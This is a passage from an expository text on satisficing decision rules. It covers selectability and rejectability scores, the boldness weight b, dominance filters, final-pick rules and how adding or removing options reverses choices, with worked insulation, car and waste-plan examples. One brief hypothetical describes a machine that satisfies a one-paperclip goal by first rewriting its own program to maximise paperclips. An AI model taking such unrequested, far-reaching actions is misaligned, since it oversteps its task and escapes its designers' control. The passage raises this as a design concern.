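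An agent with a high b is bold in the sense that it readily rejects options that might have succeeded. A homeowner with a high b, for example, is thrifty.

At b = 1, α is 1/2, and success and conserving resources have equal weight. At b = 2, α is 1/3, and conserving resources counts for twice as much as success. At b = 1/2, α is 2/3, and success counts for twice as much as conserving resources.

Stirling and colleagues, unlike Levi, allow b to exceed 1. The proof above implies that an agent can reject every option only if b is greater than 1. Allowing this seems reasonable, because an agent that rejects every option has only found that it should look for others or go without, whereas an inquirer who rejects every hypothesis believes a contradiction.

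To see how b affects the result, the agent can divide each option's selectability by its rejectability. The ratio is the highest b at which the option still passes. Levi uses the corresponding ratio for hypotheses, capped at 1, and calls it the degree of unrejectability. For the house plans, the ratios give these ranges:

| Value of b | Plans that pass |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | All four |
| Above 1/3, up to .76 | Windows, wall insulation, loft insulation |
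| Above .76, up to about 1.37 | Wall insulation, loft insulation |
| Above about 1.37, up to 11/7 (about 1.57) | Loft insulation |
| Above 11/7 | None |

Tchangani recommends calculating the two ends of this scale. Every option passes when b is at or below the smallest ratio among the options, and none passes when b is above the largest. Among his 14 cars, the most expensive has the smallest ratio, about .49. Eight cars pass at b = 1. The scale has no upper end in this example because the cheapest car has a rejectability of zero and so passes at any b.

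The ends mark out the range in which b makes a difference, but the agent still has to choose a value. If it can put a price on the benefit, it can calculate one:

b = total cost of the menu ÷ (total benefit of the menu × price the agent puts on one unit of benefit)

If a homeowner thinks that saving a kilowatt-hour a day is worth $100, then b = 10,000 ÷ (100 × 100) = 1. At $300, b is 1/3, and even the curtains just pass, since they save $900 worth of heat and cost $900. At $50, b is 2 and nothing passes, which is right because even loft insulation would save only $1,100 worth of heat for $1,400. But someone who can name such a price could compare benefits with costs directly, without using shares or b.

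The choice of b is harder for an agent that can't say how large a drawback it would accept for a given benefit. Stirling and Moon treat b = 1 as the normal setting, which in practice means accepting the exchange rate between benefits and drawbacks implied by the available options. This is a sensible starting point if those options cover a fair range, but a poor one if most of them have drawbacks too large for the benefits they offer.

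An agent can also adjust b as it goes, perhaps starting at 2 and lowering it until an option passes, much as Simon's house seller lowers an aspiration level until a buyer meets it. Tchangani describes b as a way to adjust the level of aspiration. Unlike Simon's seller, who can't tell how far the price will have to fall, the agent knows it will never need to lower b below 1. But lowering b until something passes always produces an option, even when the agent would have done better to reject them all.

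That last concern matters less for a controller, which has to apply some input at every moment. Goodrich and colleagues therefore have the designer keep b low enough that at least one input always passes.

The ratios can also show how easy the choice is. If no option's ratio makes it a clear choice, Stirling and colleagues call the problem "tense" for the agent. The agent can still decide well, but this may be a reason to gather more information or look for more options first.

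### Removing dominated options

Even an option that passes may be a poor choice, because another option may offer more and cost less. Stirling and colleagues therefore add a second filter. Option v dominates option u if

p<sub>S</sub>(v) ≥ p<sub>S</sub>(u) and p<sub>R</sub>(v) ≤ p<sub>R</sub>(u),

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. The options that no other option dominates form the equilibrium set. The ones that also pass the first test form the satisficing equilibrium set. "Equilibrium" here means that the agent cannot switch to another option and improve one score without making the other worse.

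No house plan dominates another, because each more expensive plan also saves more heat, so the second filter removes nothing. The homeowner still has wall and loft insulation to choose from.

In Tchangani's car example, car 10 has a selectability of .084 and a rejectability of .066, so it passes the first test at b = 1. That test compares a car's selectability only with its own rejectability. The second filter removes car 10 because car 12 has both a higher selectability (.092) and a lower rejectability (.045). Of the eight cars that pass the first test, the second filter removes three and leaves five.

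The filter matters most to an agent that stops early. Stirling and Moon suggest that an agent could end its search at the first option that passes, as Simon's seller would. A student who went down Tchangani's list in order would reject car 1 and take car 2, even though car 5 is cheaper and has a higher selectability.

An option can be dominated on the two scores and still be better on some attributes. Car 10 has the best road-holding of all 14 cars, and car 12 dominates it only because the student gave the four benefits equal weight. If road-holding had more than about 41% of the weight, with the rest divided equally among the other three benefits, car 10 would have the higher selectability and would survive the filter. It is therefore worth checking whether an option is dominated only because of the weights before discarding it.

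If any option in a finite menu passes the first filter, at least one option passes both. When u passes the first filter and v dominates u, v passes it too, because its selectability is at least as high and its rejectability is no higher. The agent can therefore keep replacing a dominated option with one that dominates it until it reaches an undominated option, which will also have passed the first filter.

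As Goodrich and colleagues point out, this filter compares options with each other, whereas the first compares two scores of the same option. So an agent that uses both filters makes some of the comparisons that the "better" standard was supposed to make unnecessary. These comparisons are easy, though, because the student can see that car 12 dominates car 10 without deciding how much selectability is worth a given amount of rejectability, and so doesn't need b.

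The two filters sort the options into four groups. Tchangani considers options that pass both filters the most attractive and those that fail both irrelevant, and suggests a closer look at the other two groups. If an option is dominated but passes the other filter, the agent can work out what it would take to match the option that dominates it. If an option is undominated but fails the other filter, the agent can work out what would make it pass, which may be useful in a negotiation.

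The new windows are undominated but still fail. At b = 1 they would pass if their share of the total price fell from .50 to .38, and the homeowner might ask the installer for a discount. The installer would have to lower the price to about $3,060, because a discount on the windows also lowers the total. At $3,800, which is 38% of the original $10,000, the windows would still make up 43% of the new total.

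## Picking one option, among those that pass or among all

At b = 1, wall insulation and loft insulation both pass the test and neither dominates, but the homeowner can afford only one of them. Stirling and colleagues write that the final choice depends on the decision maker's disposition. Someone on a tight budget may have to accept a modest result, while someone who doesn't mind the cost doesn't have to give up any performance. The homeowner still needs a rule for turning that disposition into a choice.

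### Three rules for the final pick

Goodrich and colleagues define three rules, which they name after their terms for the two scores, accuracy and liability:

| Final pick | Their name for it | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Most selectable | most accurate | highest p<sub>S</sub>(u) |
| Least rejectable | least liable | lowest p<sub>R</sub>(u) |
| Highest net score | most discriminating | highest p<sub>S</sub>(u) − b p<sub>R</sub>(u) |

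Picking the most selectable option is aggressive, because the agent pursues the goal at the risk of excessive liability. Goodrich and colleagues suggest it when the options differ a lot in accuracy and little in liability. Picking the least rejectable option is conservative, because the agent will compromise the goal to reduce liability. They suggest it when the options differ a lot in liability but not in accuracy. In all three of their control problems, they pick the option with the highest net score.

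Their advice on the first two rules works as a shortcut. If every plan cost about $2,700, the homeowner could ignore price and choose the one that saved the most heat, which would rarely differ from the choice by net score. But the four plans range from .03 to .38 in selectability and from .09 to .50 in rejectability, so the homeowner can't safely ignore either score.

The first two rules also need a way to break ties. If two installers offer the same heat saving at different prices, their plans are equally selectable, and an agent that looks only at selectability might take the more expensive one. Choosing by net score avoids this whenever b is above zero, because an option that dominates another always has a higher net score. The chosen option is therefore never dominated, and the agent can skip the second filter.

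Controllers with a continuous range of inputs have a further possibility, which is to mix the two extremes. For one common type of control problem, Goodrich and colleagues let the designer choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and apply

λ × (most accurate input) + (1 − λ) × (least liable input).

Suppose the heater's power could take any value from 1 to 3, with 1 requiring the least effort and 3 being the most accurate. Setting λ at .5 would give a power of 2. A λ near 0 saves effort but leaves the system further from its target, and some λ between 0 and 1 gives the highest net score. This method works for forces and heater settings, but not for choosing between insulating the walls and insulating the loft, because no plan lies halfway between them.

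### Picking from all the plans or only from those that pass

The homeowner could apply any of the three rules to all four plans, or only to the two that pass. These are the net scores at b = 1:

| Plan | Selectability | Rejectability | Net score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new windows | .38 | .50 | −.12 | no |
| B: wall insulation | .37 | .27 | .10 | yes |
| C: loft insulation | .22 | .14 | .08 | yes |
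| D: thick curtains | .03 | .09 | −.06 | no |

If the homeowner keeps these scores fixed and doesn't recompute them after two plans drop out, the rules give these results:

| Final pick | Among all four | Among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Most selectable | Windows (.38) | Wall insulation (.37) |
| Least rejectable | Curtains (.09) | Loft insulation (.14) |
| Highest net score | Wall insulation (.10) | Wall insulation (.10) |

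The first two rules give different answers with and without the test. Without it, a homeowner who cared only about heat would pay $2,300 more for windows than for wall insulation to save one extra kilowatt-hour a day, and one who cared only about price would buy curtains and still have a cold house.

Goodrich and colleagues present the first two rules as limiting cases of the third, in which b shrinks to zero or grows without limit. This is correct for the final pick, but to get the results in the right-hand column, the homeowner has to keep b at 1 in the test and change it only in the final pick. With b at zero in the test as well, every plan would pass and the windows would win, while a very large b would let no plan pass.

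### Why the test doesn't change the net-score pick

Wall insulation has the highest net score in both columns, and this is not a coincidence. Write an option's net score as

n(u) = p<sub>S</sub>(u) − b p<sub>R</sub>(u).

An option passes the test exactly when n(u) is at least 0. Suppose that at least one option, v, passes, and let w be any option that fails. Then

n(w) < 0 ≤ n(v).

So the option with the highest net score on the menu must pass, and therefore also has the highest net score among the options that pass. If several options tie for first place, all of them pass.

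An agent that picks by net score, with the same b, therefore doesn't need to find the satisficing set first. It can find the highest net score and check that it isn't negative.

That check matters only if no option passes, which requires b to be above 1. At b = 2, the net scores are −.62 for windows, −.17 for wall insulation, −.06 for loft insulation and −.15 for curtains. Loft insulation has the highest score, but a homeowner who follows the test buys none of the four.

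Tchangani ranks the passing options by giving each a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the weighted total of selectability must be at least b times that of rejectability. In his waste-management example, seven of the 11 plans pass at b = 1. Plan IIC gets the largest weight, .160, and plan IA the smallest, .134.

His requirement doesn't determine this ranking. Every passing plan has a selectability of at least b times its rejectability, so any positive weights that add up to 1 would meet the requirement, including equal ones. But the weights he reports put the plans in the same order as their net scores, so an agent could rank by net score directly.

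Plan IIC has the highest selectability (.167) and the highest net score (.056). It stays first when Tchangani makes either of the two objectives 80% more important than the other. It was also the plan chosen in the original Finnish study, although Tchangani set up the problem somewhat differently.

### Using a different weight for the final pick

Suppose the agent tests with b but makes the final pick with another weight, c, choosing the option with the highest value of p<sub>S</sub>(u) − c p<sub>R</sub>(u). Setting c at 0 gives the most selectable option, and a large enough c gives the least rejectable one. The new score is related to the old one as follows:

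p<sub>S</sub>(u) − c p<sub>R</sub>(u) = n(u) + (b − c) p<sub>R</sub>(u)

If c equals b, the last term disappears and the proof above applies. If c is lower than b, the last term is a bonus that grows with an option's rejectability. A failing option can then win only if it is more rejectable than every option that passes, since it has to make up for its lower net score. If c is higher than b, the last term is a penalty, and a failing option can win only if it is less rejectable than every option that passes. So the test keeps an agent with a low c from accepting too much rejectability for the selectability it gains, and an agent with a high c from giving up too much selectability to reduce rejectability.

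For the house plans, with the test at b = 1, the winners are:

| Weight c in the final pick | Among all four | Among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Below about .04 | Windows | Wall insulation |
| About .04 to 1.15 | Wall insulation | Wall insulation |
| About 1.15 to 3.8 | Loft insulation | Loft insulation |
| Above 3.8 | Curtains | Loft insulation |

At c = .02, for example, the windows score .38 − .02 × .50 = .370 and wall insulation scores .37 − .02 × .27 = .365. The windows have the highest score of all four options but fail the test. At c = 4, the curtains score highest, at −.33 to loft insulation's −.34, and they also fail. Between these extremes, c can differ a good deal from b without the test changing which option is picked.

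There is no obvious reason to weigh costs differently at the two stages. Suppose the homeowner sets b at 1.3, which values a daily kilowatt-hour at about $77. Wall and loft insulation both still pass, and a homeowner who then picks the most selectable option takes wall insulation. It saves 15 kilowatt-hours a day more than loft insulation and costs $1,300 more. That is about $87 for each extra daily kilowatt-hour, which is more than the homeowner thinks it is worth. Picking by net score leads to the better choice here, loft insulation, which scores .038 against .019 for wall insulation.

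Passing the test means that wall insulation is worth its whole price at the rate the homeowner has set. The mistake is to infer that the step up from loft to wall insulation is also worth the extra price.

Two weights make more sense when different people carry out the two stages. A landlord who pays for heating might approve any plan that offers enough heat for the money, and let the tenant choose from the approved plans. The tenant, who pays nothing, will reasonably choose the warmest. A single agent might also use two weights if it treats b as a minimum standard and has no firm view about how to trade benefits against costs among the options that meet it.

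Using two weights can also make an agent pick a plan with higher rejectability when it raises b to be more careful with resources. In Tchangani's waste example, plan IIB has the lowest rejectability of all 11 plans, .058, and passes at b = 1, so an agent that picks the least rejectable passing plan takes it. At b = 1.2, IIB just fails, with a selectability of .0691 when it needs .0694. Only three plans still pass, and the least rejectable of them is IIC, at .111, nearly twice the rejectability of IIB.

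This can't happen with the net score. If b rises and the menu stays the same, either the agent picks an option whose rejectability is no higher than that of its previous pick, or no option passes.

The net score is also limited, because some undominated options can never win. Goodrich and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen with smooth curves when selectability bends downwards and rejectability bends upwards. Every undominated input then has the highest net score at some b, so a designer can reach any of them by adjusting b. Similarly, each of the four house plans wins among all four over some range of c.

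With a short list of options, an option can pass and be undominated yet not have the highest score at any weight. Tchangani's plan IIA, for example, has a selectability of .110 and a rejectability of .094. It passes at b = 1, and no other plan dominates it. But plan IIC has a higher score than IIA at any weight below about 3.4, and plan IIB has a higher score than IIA at any weight above about 1.1, so at least one of them beats IIA at every weight.

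Tchangani mentions this weakness as a known drawback of methods that combine objectives by weighting them. An agent could choose plan IIA with a different kind of rule, such as taking the most selectable plan whose rejectability is at most .10. This would suit a region with a fixed budget for waste, but it brings back a preset level, which Stirling and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Choosing the cheapest acceptable house

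Economists have studied similar rules, in which a person first narrows down the options and then chooses by a second criterion. A buyer might list the acceptable houses and take the cheapest. Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), in *Two-stage threshold representations*, give the general form. From a menu A, the person chooses the option x with the highest value of g(x) among those for which

f(x) ≥ θ(A).

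Here f is the first criterion, g is the second, and θ(A) is the threshold, which may differ from menu to menu.

The selectability test fits this form if an option's raw benefit and cost don't depend on the menu. Let f be an option's benefit divided by its cost, and let the threshold be b times the menu's total benefit divided by its total cost. The result is the most selectable passing option if g is the raw benefit, and the least rejectable one if g is the negative of the raw cost. The net-score pick doesn't fit in general, because g must stay the same on every menu, and an option's net score changes when the totals do.

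The second criterion may be unrelated to what the person wants. In *Satisficing behavior with a secondary criterion* (Tyson, 2015), the first stage uses preferences that the person perceives only imperfectly, and the second may reflect how noticeable an option is or how it looks on the surface. For example, the homeowner might choose whichever kind of insulation has the larger picture in the brochure. In other models of the same form, the first stage determines which options the person notices or considers, and the second measures how good those options are for the person.

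A second stage can greatly widen the range of behaviour a theory allows. Manzini and colleagues prove that if a person always ends up with exactly one option, the two-stage form can describe any pattern of choices. A second stage adds nothing for an ordinary maximiser, because someone who breaks ties by a second ranking behaves just like someone with a single, more detailed ranking.

To apply their construction to the house plans, let f favour cheaper plans and g favour more expensive ones, so that the rule becomes "take the most expensive plan within the budget". If someone chooses curtains from all four plans, a budget of $900 for that menu explains the choice. If the same person chooses windows when the only alternative is curtains, a budget of $5,000 for that menu explains it. Some budget can account for any choice, so the rule predicts nothing unless something limits how the budget may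 vary between menus.

The form excludes some patterns of choice when a person may find several options equally choosable. Suppose someone would take any of x, y and z when all three are available, but would take only x from x and y, only y from y and z, and only z from x and z. The second criterion must then rate all three equally, so the first would have to rate x above y, y above z and z above x, which is impossible.

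This result is a reason to state the threshold as well as the final pick. The selectability rule does this, because b and the raw figures determine the threshold for every menu. But if an observer can choose a new b to explain each decision, the rule constrains those decisions much less.

Economists' main complaint about such rules is that they ignore trade-offs. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, ask who would give up a house in a much more desirable neighbourhood to save a few dollars, as someone who always buys the cheapest acceptable house would. They suggest that such rigid rules may be even less realistic than the calculations of a textbook maximiser.

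The complaint applies equally to picking the least rejectable passing option and picking the most selectable one. Under either rule, any difference in one score, however small, outweighs any difference in the other. The complaint doesn't apply in the same way to picking by net score, because a large enough advantage in selectability can make up for any disadvantage in rejectability.

Manzini and Mariotti's own remedy is to ignore small differences, an idea they take from the psychologist Amos Tversky. The person goes through the criteria in order of importance and, on each one, removes every option that falls short of the best remaining option by more than a fixed amount.

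Suppose three acceptable houses cost $200,000, $200,800 and $201,600, and each is in a much better neighbourhood than the one before. A buyer who ignores price differences of up to $1,000 first removes the third house, which costs $1,600 more than the cheapest. The other two differ by only $800, so the buyer chooses between them by neighbourhood and takes the second.

This avoids losing a good neighbourhood over a few dollars, but it can make a person's choices between pairs circular. The buyer would take the second house over the first and the third over the second, because the prices in each pair are close. But the first and third houses differ enough in price to matter, so the buyer would take the first over the third. The procedure still gives a definite answer when all three are available.

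It also requires the agent to decide which differences are small. The two passing house plans differ in rejectability by .13. A homeowner who compares rejectability first would choose loft insulation when ignoring differences of up to .10, but wall insulation when ignoring differences of up to .15.

Manzini and Mariotti add that combining two considerations into an index only creates a new criterion, which a person can also apply too rigidly. This objection applies to the net score. Wall insulation's net score is only .02 higher than loft insulation's, and the homeowner might sensibly ignore that difference if the loft installer can come a month earlier and the scores don't include the wait.

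### Does a satisficer have a defined way of behaving?

A standard of "good enough" determines which options an agent may take, but not which of them it will take. Some therefore object that satisficing leaves an agent's behaviour undefined. Someone who knows a maximiser's goal and options can work out what it will do, except when options tie for best. To predict a satisficer, they may also need to know the order in which it considers its options, or whatever else determines its choice among those that pass.

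Goodrich and colleagues make a related point about Simon's procedure, which they call an "under-specified algorithm".

The gap matters most to someone designing a machine. Suppose a machine only has to make one paperclip, which it can do by pressing a button. It could also meet this standard by first rewriting its own program to make as many paperclips as possible, and then pressing the button. If the standard covers only the first paperclip, both options are good enough, and the machine has no reason under that standard to choose the harmless one.

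Rejectability helps here if the designer counts the right drawbacks. If both courses are certain to produce the paperclip, they are equally selectable. If rejectability includes the resources and risks of the rewrite, pressing the button dominates the rewrite, so the second filter removes the rewrite. But if the designer counts only the effort of pressing the button, the two courses have the same scores, and none of the three final picks can distinguish between them.

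Some of the theory's supporters don't see it as a defect that the rule can leave more than one option. Stirling and Moon argue that being good enough comes in degrees, unlike being best, so one shouldn't demand a unique solution. Goodrich and colleagues write that, from a strictly satisficing point of view, a designer can choose any option that passes and be confident that its performance is justifiable.

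How much the agent loses by taking an arbitrary passing option depends on the options available. The homeowner can lose at most .02 in net score, by taking loft instead of wall insulation. In the waste example, the region could end up with plan IA, which has a net score of .003, instead of plan IIC, which has .056. Both plans pass, but the difference is large compared with the scores themselves.

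Adding a rule for the final pick answers the objection, except when options tie, but the rule relies on an assumption that the test doesn't supply. Two of the homeowner's plans pass the test, and the homeowner's attitude to cost then decides between them. Taking the first plan that passes would also settle the choice, but the result would depend on the order of the list. The homeowner would get wall insulation by reading from A to D and loft insulation by reading from D to A.

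Picking by the net score with the same b adds the least to the rule, because the agent has already chosen b for the test. But by the proof above, the agent will then act like one that maximises the net score over the whole menu, except when nothing passes. Its behaviour is well defined, but the test's only remaining effect is to reject the option with the highest net score.

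## How adding or removing options changes which one looks best

The homeowner has so far kept the scores from the original menu, even after rejecting two of the four plans. But selectability and rejectability are shares of the menu's totals, so adding or removing a plan changes them. If the homeowner removes windows and curtains from the menu and scores the other two plans again, both the scores and the winner change.

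### The ratio form of the test

Write S(u) for an option's benefit and R(u) for its cost, both before the agent turns them into shares, and S(M) and R(M) for the totals of the menu M. The option passes if

S(u) ÷ S(M) ≥ b × R(u) ÷ R(M).

As long as these figures are positive, the agent can multiply both sides by S(M) and divide both by R(u):

S(u) ÷ R(u) ≥ b × S(M) ÷ R(M).

The left side is the option's own benefit-to-cost ratio. The right side is the standard that ratio has to meet, and every option on the menu contributes to it. For the four house plans at b = 1, the standard is 1 kilowatt-hour a day for every $100.

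The menu's ratio is also an average of the options' ratios, weighted by cost. With r(u) for S(u) ÷ R(u),

S(M) ÷ R(M) = Σ R(u) r(u) ÷ Σ R(u).

An expensive option influences the standard more than a cheap one does. The windows account for half the total price and therefore half the average.

In their 1999 paper, Goodrich and colleagues wrote that an agent can tell whether an option is good enough "without reference to other options". This is correct for that paper because its two values are plain payoffs. Stirling and colleagues also describe each option as receiving "individual scrutiny", but they use shares. With shares, whether an option passes depends on the other options, much as a student's result depends on the rest of the class when the pass mark is the class average.

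### Removing options

Suppose the homeowner drops the windows and the curtains, which both failed, and recomputes the scores. The remaining plans together save 59 kilowatt-hours a day and cost $4,100.

| Plan | Selectability | Rejectability | Net score at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: wall insulation | 37 ÷ 59 = .627 | 27 ÷ 41 = .659 | −.031 |
| C: loft insulation | 22 ÷ 59 = .373 | 14 ÷ 41 = .341 | .031 |

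Wall insulation was the best plan by net score and now fails the test. Neither its price nor the heat it saves has changed.

To see how much stricter the test has become, translate it back into the original scores. The new selectability is p<sub>S</sub>(u) ÷ .59 and the new rejectability is p<sub>R</sub>(u) ÷ .41, so an option passes if

p<sub>S</sub>(u) ÷ .59 ≥ b p<sub>R</sub>(u) ÷ .41, or p<sub>S</sub>(u) ≥ (.59 ÷ .41) b p<sub>R</sub>(u).

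Since .59 ÷ .41 is about 1.44, rescaling has the same effect as keeping the old scores and raising b from 1 to 1.44. Wall insulation passes only if b is no more than about 1.37, so it fails after rescaling.

An agent that rescales after dropping the options that fail always raises its standard, whatever the value of b, even if it didn't decide to. Every option that passes has a higher ratio than every option that fails, so the passing group as a whole has a higher ratio than the failing group. The original menu's ratio is a weighted average of the two groups' ratios, so it lies between them, and removing the failing group leaves only the higher ratio.

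Removing one plan can change the final pick. If only the windows are removed, wall and loft insulation both still pass, but their net scores become .057 and .075 respectively, so loft insulation ranks first. The effective b is now .62 ÷ .50 = 1.24, which is above the weight of about 1.15 at which loft insulation overtakes wall insulation.

When only one plan is available, the test gives no information about how good it is. The plan's selectability and rejectability are both 1 regardless of its quality, so it always passes at b = 1 and fails at b = 1.01.

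These reversals matter in practice because people often work from a shortlist. An adviser might apply the test to all four plans and send the homeowner the two that pass. If the homeowner then scores the shortlist with the same b, wall insulation fails. The two reach different results from the same figures and the same weighting of heat against money, only because the adviser's scoring included the discarded plans.

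### Adding an option nobody wants

Now suppose the homeowner has all four plans and a salesman adds plan E, a carved oak front door that saves 1 kilowatt-hour a day and costs $10,000. The total savings rise to 101 kilowatt-hours a day and the total cost rises to $20,000.

| Plan | Selectability | Rejectability | Passes at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: new windows | 38 ÷ 101 = .376 | 50 ÷ 200 = .25 | yes |
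| B: wall insulation | .366 | .135 | yes |
| C: loft insulation | .218 | .07 | yes |
| D: thick curtains | .030 | .045 | no |
| E: oak door | .010 | .50 | no |

Adding the door lowers the standard to about half a kilowatt-hour per $100, so the windows now pass. A homeowner who picks the most selectable passing plan switches from wall insulation to windows, even though the door is a poor purchase. The door costs $10,000, but any price above about $3,300 would let the windows pass. A window salesman who knew how the homeowner decides would have a reason to include the door in the brochure.

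The net-score pick holds up better here. Wall insulation still leads, with .231 against .148 for loft insulation and .126 for the windows.

Every other plan dominates the door, so the homeowner could rule it out before calculating any scores, much as Goodrich and colleagues score only undominated inputs in their first control problem. Checking for dominated options needs only the raw figures, because dividing by a total doesn't change their order. This check also helps in the heater example if the heater has a fourth setting that would leave the room 1 degree too warm. Adding that setting makes the highest of the original three pass, at .36 against .30, although it failed before. But the fourth setting takes more power than the third and leaves the room further from its target, so a controller that removes dominated settings first leaves it out of the totals.

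This doesn't protect against an option that is absurd but undominated. Suppose plan E is instead handmade windows that save 39 kilowatt-hours a day, one more than plan A, and cost $100,000. No other plan saves as much heat, so none dominates it. When this plan is included, all four original plans pass, even the curtains.

### Testing again and again

If dropping the failures raises the standard, the homeowner could test the survivors again, drop those that fail, and continue until no more plans fail. At b = 1 this always ends with the option or options that have the highest benefit-to-cost ratio. The proof assumes a finite menu and positive costs, and uses the fact that the menu's ratio is a weighted average:

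1. The highest ratio on a menu is never below the average, so the options that have it pass every round.
2. If the ratios aren't all equal, the lowest one is below the average, because every option has a positive weight. At least one option then fails and drops out.
3. The menu is finite, so the rounds must end. They can end only when all the remaining ratios are equal, and by step 1 the options with the highest ratio are among those remaining.

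For the house plans, the first round removes windows and curtains, the second removes wall insulation, and loft insulation is left.

When b is above 1, repeated testing eventually rejects every option. Each round must reject at least one, because if all the remaining options passed, summing p<sub>S</sub>(u) ≥ b p<sub>R</sub>(u) over them would give 1 ≥ b, which is false. When b is below 1, testing may stop while several options remain. At b = .9, for example, the homeowner rejects windows and curtains in the first round and then keeps both kinds of insulation.

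Repeating the test can leave only a poor option. In Tchangani's example, a student who wants a sporty car chooses among 14 cars, and eight pass the first round at b = 1. If the student recomputes the shares after each round from the same scaled attributes, three cars pass the second round and only car 06 passes the third. Car 06 is the cheapest, but it has the slowest acceleration, the worst brakes and the lowest selectability of all 14.

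The definition of the scores allows an agent to repeat the test on the options that survive each round, since they form a menu like any other, although the theory does not require it to.

### Contraction consistency

These examples violate a condition that economists call contraction consistency. It requires that if an agent would choose an option from a menu, it would also choose that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Masatlioglu and Nakajima (2007), in *A Theory of Choice by Elimination*, illustrate it with the economist Amartya Sen's example that if the world champion in some sport is a Pakistani, that person must also be the champion of Pakistan. They add that theorists have often treated the condition as a minimum requirement of rationality.

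If the agent recomputes the scores for every menu, with b at 1, some rules meet the condition and others break it:

| Rule | Meets the condition? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any option that passes | no | Wall insulation passes among four plans but fails against loft insulation alone |
| Most selectable that passes | no | The homeowner picks windows with the $10,000 door on the menu and wall insulation without it |
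| Least rejectable that passes | no | If the door costs $25,000, curtains pass and win; without the door, loft insulation wins |
| Highest net score | no | Wall insulation wins among four plans, loft insulation wins between the two |
| Most selectable of all | yes | This is always the plan that saves the most heat |
| Least rejectable of all | yes | This is always the cheapest plan |

Adding or removing options doesn't change how the last two rules rank the others, because each rule uses only one score, and dividing every option's score by the same total keeps them in the same order. The ranking can change when a rule combines two scores whose totals change by different proportions.

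A homeowner who breaks the condition could lose money. Suppose the homeowner has booked wall insulation and always prefers the plan with the highest net score. An installer offers only wall and loft insulation. Loft scores higher, so the homeowner pays $5 to switch. The installer then shows all four brochures. Wall insulation has the highest score again, so the homeowner pays $5 to switch back. The installer can repeat this for as long as the homeowner keeps recomputing the scores and paying.

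Masatlioglu and Nakajima discuss such "money pumps" and propose a weaker condition that prevents them. Each menu must contain at least one acceptable option that stays acceptable on every smaller menu that includes it. The test alone meets this condition when b is 1 or less, because the option with the highest ratio always passes. A homeowner who has booked loft insulation, and who would pay to leave a plan only if it failed the test, would never pay the installer to switch among these four plans. The money pump therefore comes from the final pick by net score, which lets only one option win on each menu.

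### What Tyson proves about satisficing

A satisficer may have a good reason to violate contraction consistency. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) describes a person who has settled preferences but doesn't always notice them. The more options there are, the harder it is to notice that one is better than another. Someone comparing 20 brochures may accept two kinds of insulation without realising that one is slightly better, but notice the difference when comparing only those two.

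Tyson assumes that a person who notices a preference between two options on a menu still notices it when other options are removed. In his example, options w, x, y and z are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the chooser. Faced with all four, the chooser notices only that w is worse than the rest, and would accept x, y or z. Without w, the chooser notices that z beats the other two and accepts only z. Removing w therefore makes x and y unacceptable.

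This is satisficing with a threshold that depends on the menu, falling at 1 on the menu of four and 3 once w is removed. Tyson (2007) summarises the central result in *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion*, a later version of the work. If larger menus are harder to see clearly, giving up the assumption that people perceive all their preferences is equivalent to giving up contraction consistency.

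Some restrictions remain. Tyson proves that a pattern of choices fits this account, with preferences that are orderly enough, exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Choices between pairs never go round in a circle.
- When a menu grows and any of the old options is still acceptable, every option that was acceptable before remains so.

For a threshold rule on a finite set of options, the second condition limits how the threshold can move when options are added. The threshold can fall or stay the same, but it can rise only if it ends up above every old option.

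At b = 1, the selectability test meets the first condition but can violate the second. It meets the first because between two plans it always favours the one with the higher ratio. To see how it can violate the second, suppose a subsidised plan F saves 90 kilowatt-hours a day for $3,000. Adding it to the original four plans raises the totals to 190 kilowatt-hours and $13,000, which raises the standard from 1 to about 1.46. Loft and wall insulation both passed before, but now only loft insulation does, with a ratio of 1.57 against 1.37 for wall insulation.

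Tyson's chooser would not do this, because adding options to a menu can't make a difference between the existing ones easier to notice. Limited perception therefore explains why some satisficers break contraction consistency, but it doesn't justify the way the selectability test breaks it. The test still belongs to Tyson's wider class of threshold rules, which require only a consistent ranking of the options, in this case by benefit-to-cost ratio.

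### When the menu should matter

An agent can learn something about the options from the menu itself. Masatlioglu and Nakajima describe a diner who wants to impress a friend and orders any wine priced at or above the median on the list. If the list has an expensive, a moderate and a cheap wine, the diner would order either of the first two. If the cheap wine is removed, the diner would order only the expensive one. This violates contraction consistency, but it makes sense for someone who uses price as a guide to quality and believes the cheapest wine on a list is never worth drinking.

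Tyson cites a sharper example from Sen, in which someone who would happily accept tea from an acquaintance might leave if offered a choice between tea and heroin.

A homeowner might also learn from a menu. Someone who has never bought insulation doesn't know what a kilowatt-hour ought to cost, and four quotes give a rough idea. A reasonable first step is to reject any plan that offers worse value than the quotes as a whole. But the homeowner still knows what the windows cost after ruling them out. If the menu matters because it provides information, the standard should depend on everything the homeowner has seen, including the plans already ruled out, which is a reason not to rescale. By the same reasoning, the oak door should get little weight, because the homeowner can learn almost nothing about the price of insulation from the price of a door.

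In Levi's theory of belief, which answers get rejected also depends on the list of possibilities. In the example from Olsson, the inquirer with q at .3 rejects white because its probability of .09 is just below the threshold of .1. Suppose the inquirer splits blue into light and dark blue, and again treats all the answers as equally informative. The value of rejecting each one drops from 1/3 to 1/4, so the threshold drops to .075 and the inquirer no longer rejects white.

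Dependence on the set of options is easier to defend for beliefs than for choices. The inquirer's list covers every possibility, divided to suit the question, whereas a menu of house plans is only what some installers happened to offer. Rescaling also has a clear meaning for probabilities. If an experiment rules out blue, the inquirer should divide the probabilities of red and white by their sum, because the evidence against blue makes both more likely. But learning that the windows are out of stock is not evidence about how well wall insulation works.

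The effort of choosing carefully may also justify menu dependence. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) study decision makers who must exert effort to make their choices less random. They show that weighing this effort against the value of the outcomes leads to the same behaviour as normalisation, a computation that researchers have found in the brain's representation of value. Their account relaxes the classical requirement that irrelevant alternatives make no difference, which could explain why a person chooses less reliably from some menus than from others. It gives less support to the reversals above, which involve no randomness and come from dividing benefits and costs by separate totals.

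Adding or removing an option can also change the other options themselves. If the wall and loft installers share scaffolding, withdrawing one plan may make the other more expensive. The homeowner should then correct the remaining plan's price, which doesn't require rescaling.

### Three remedies

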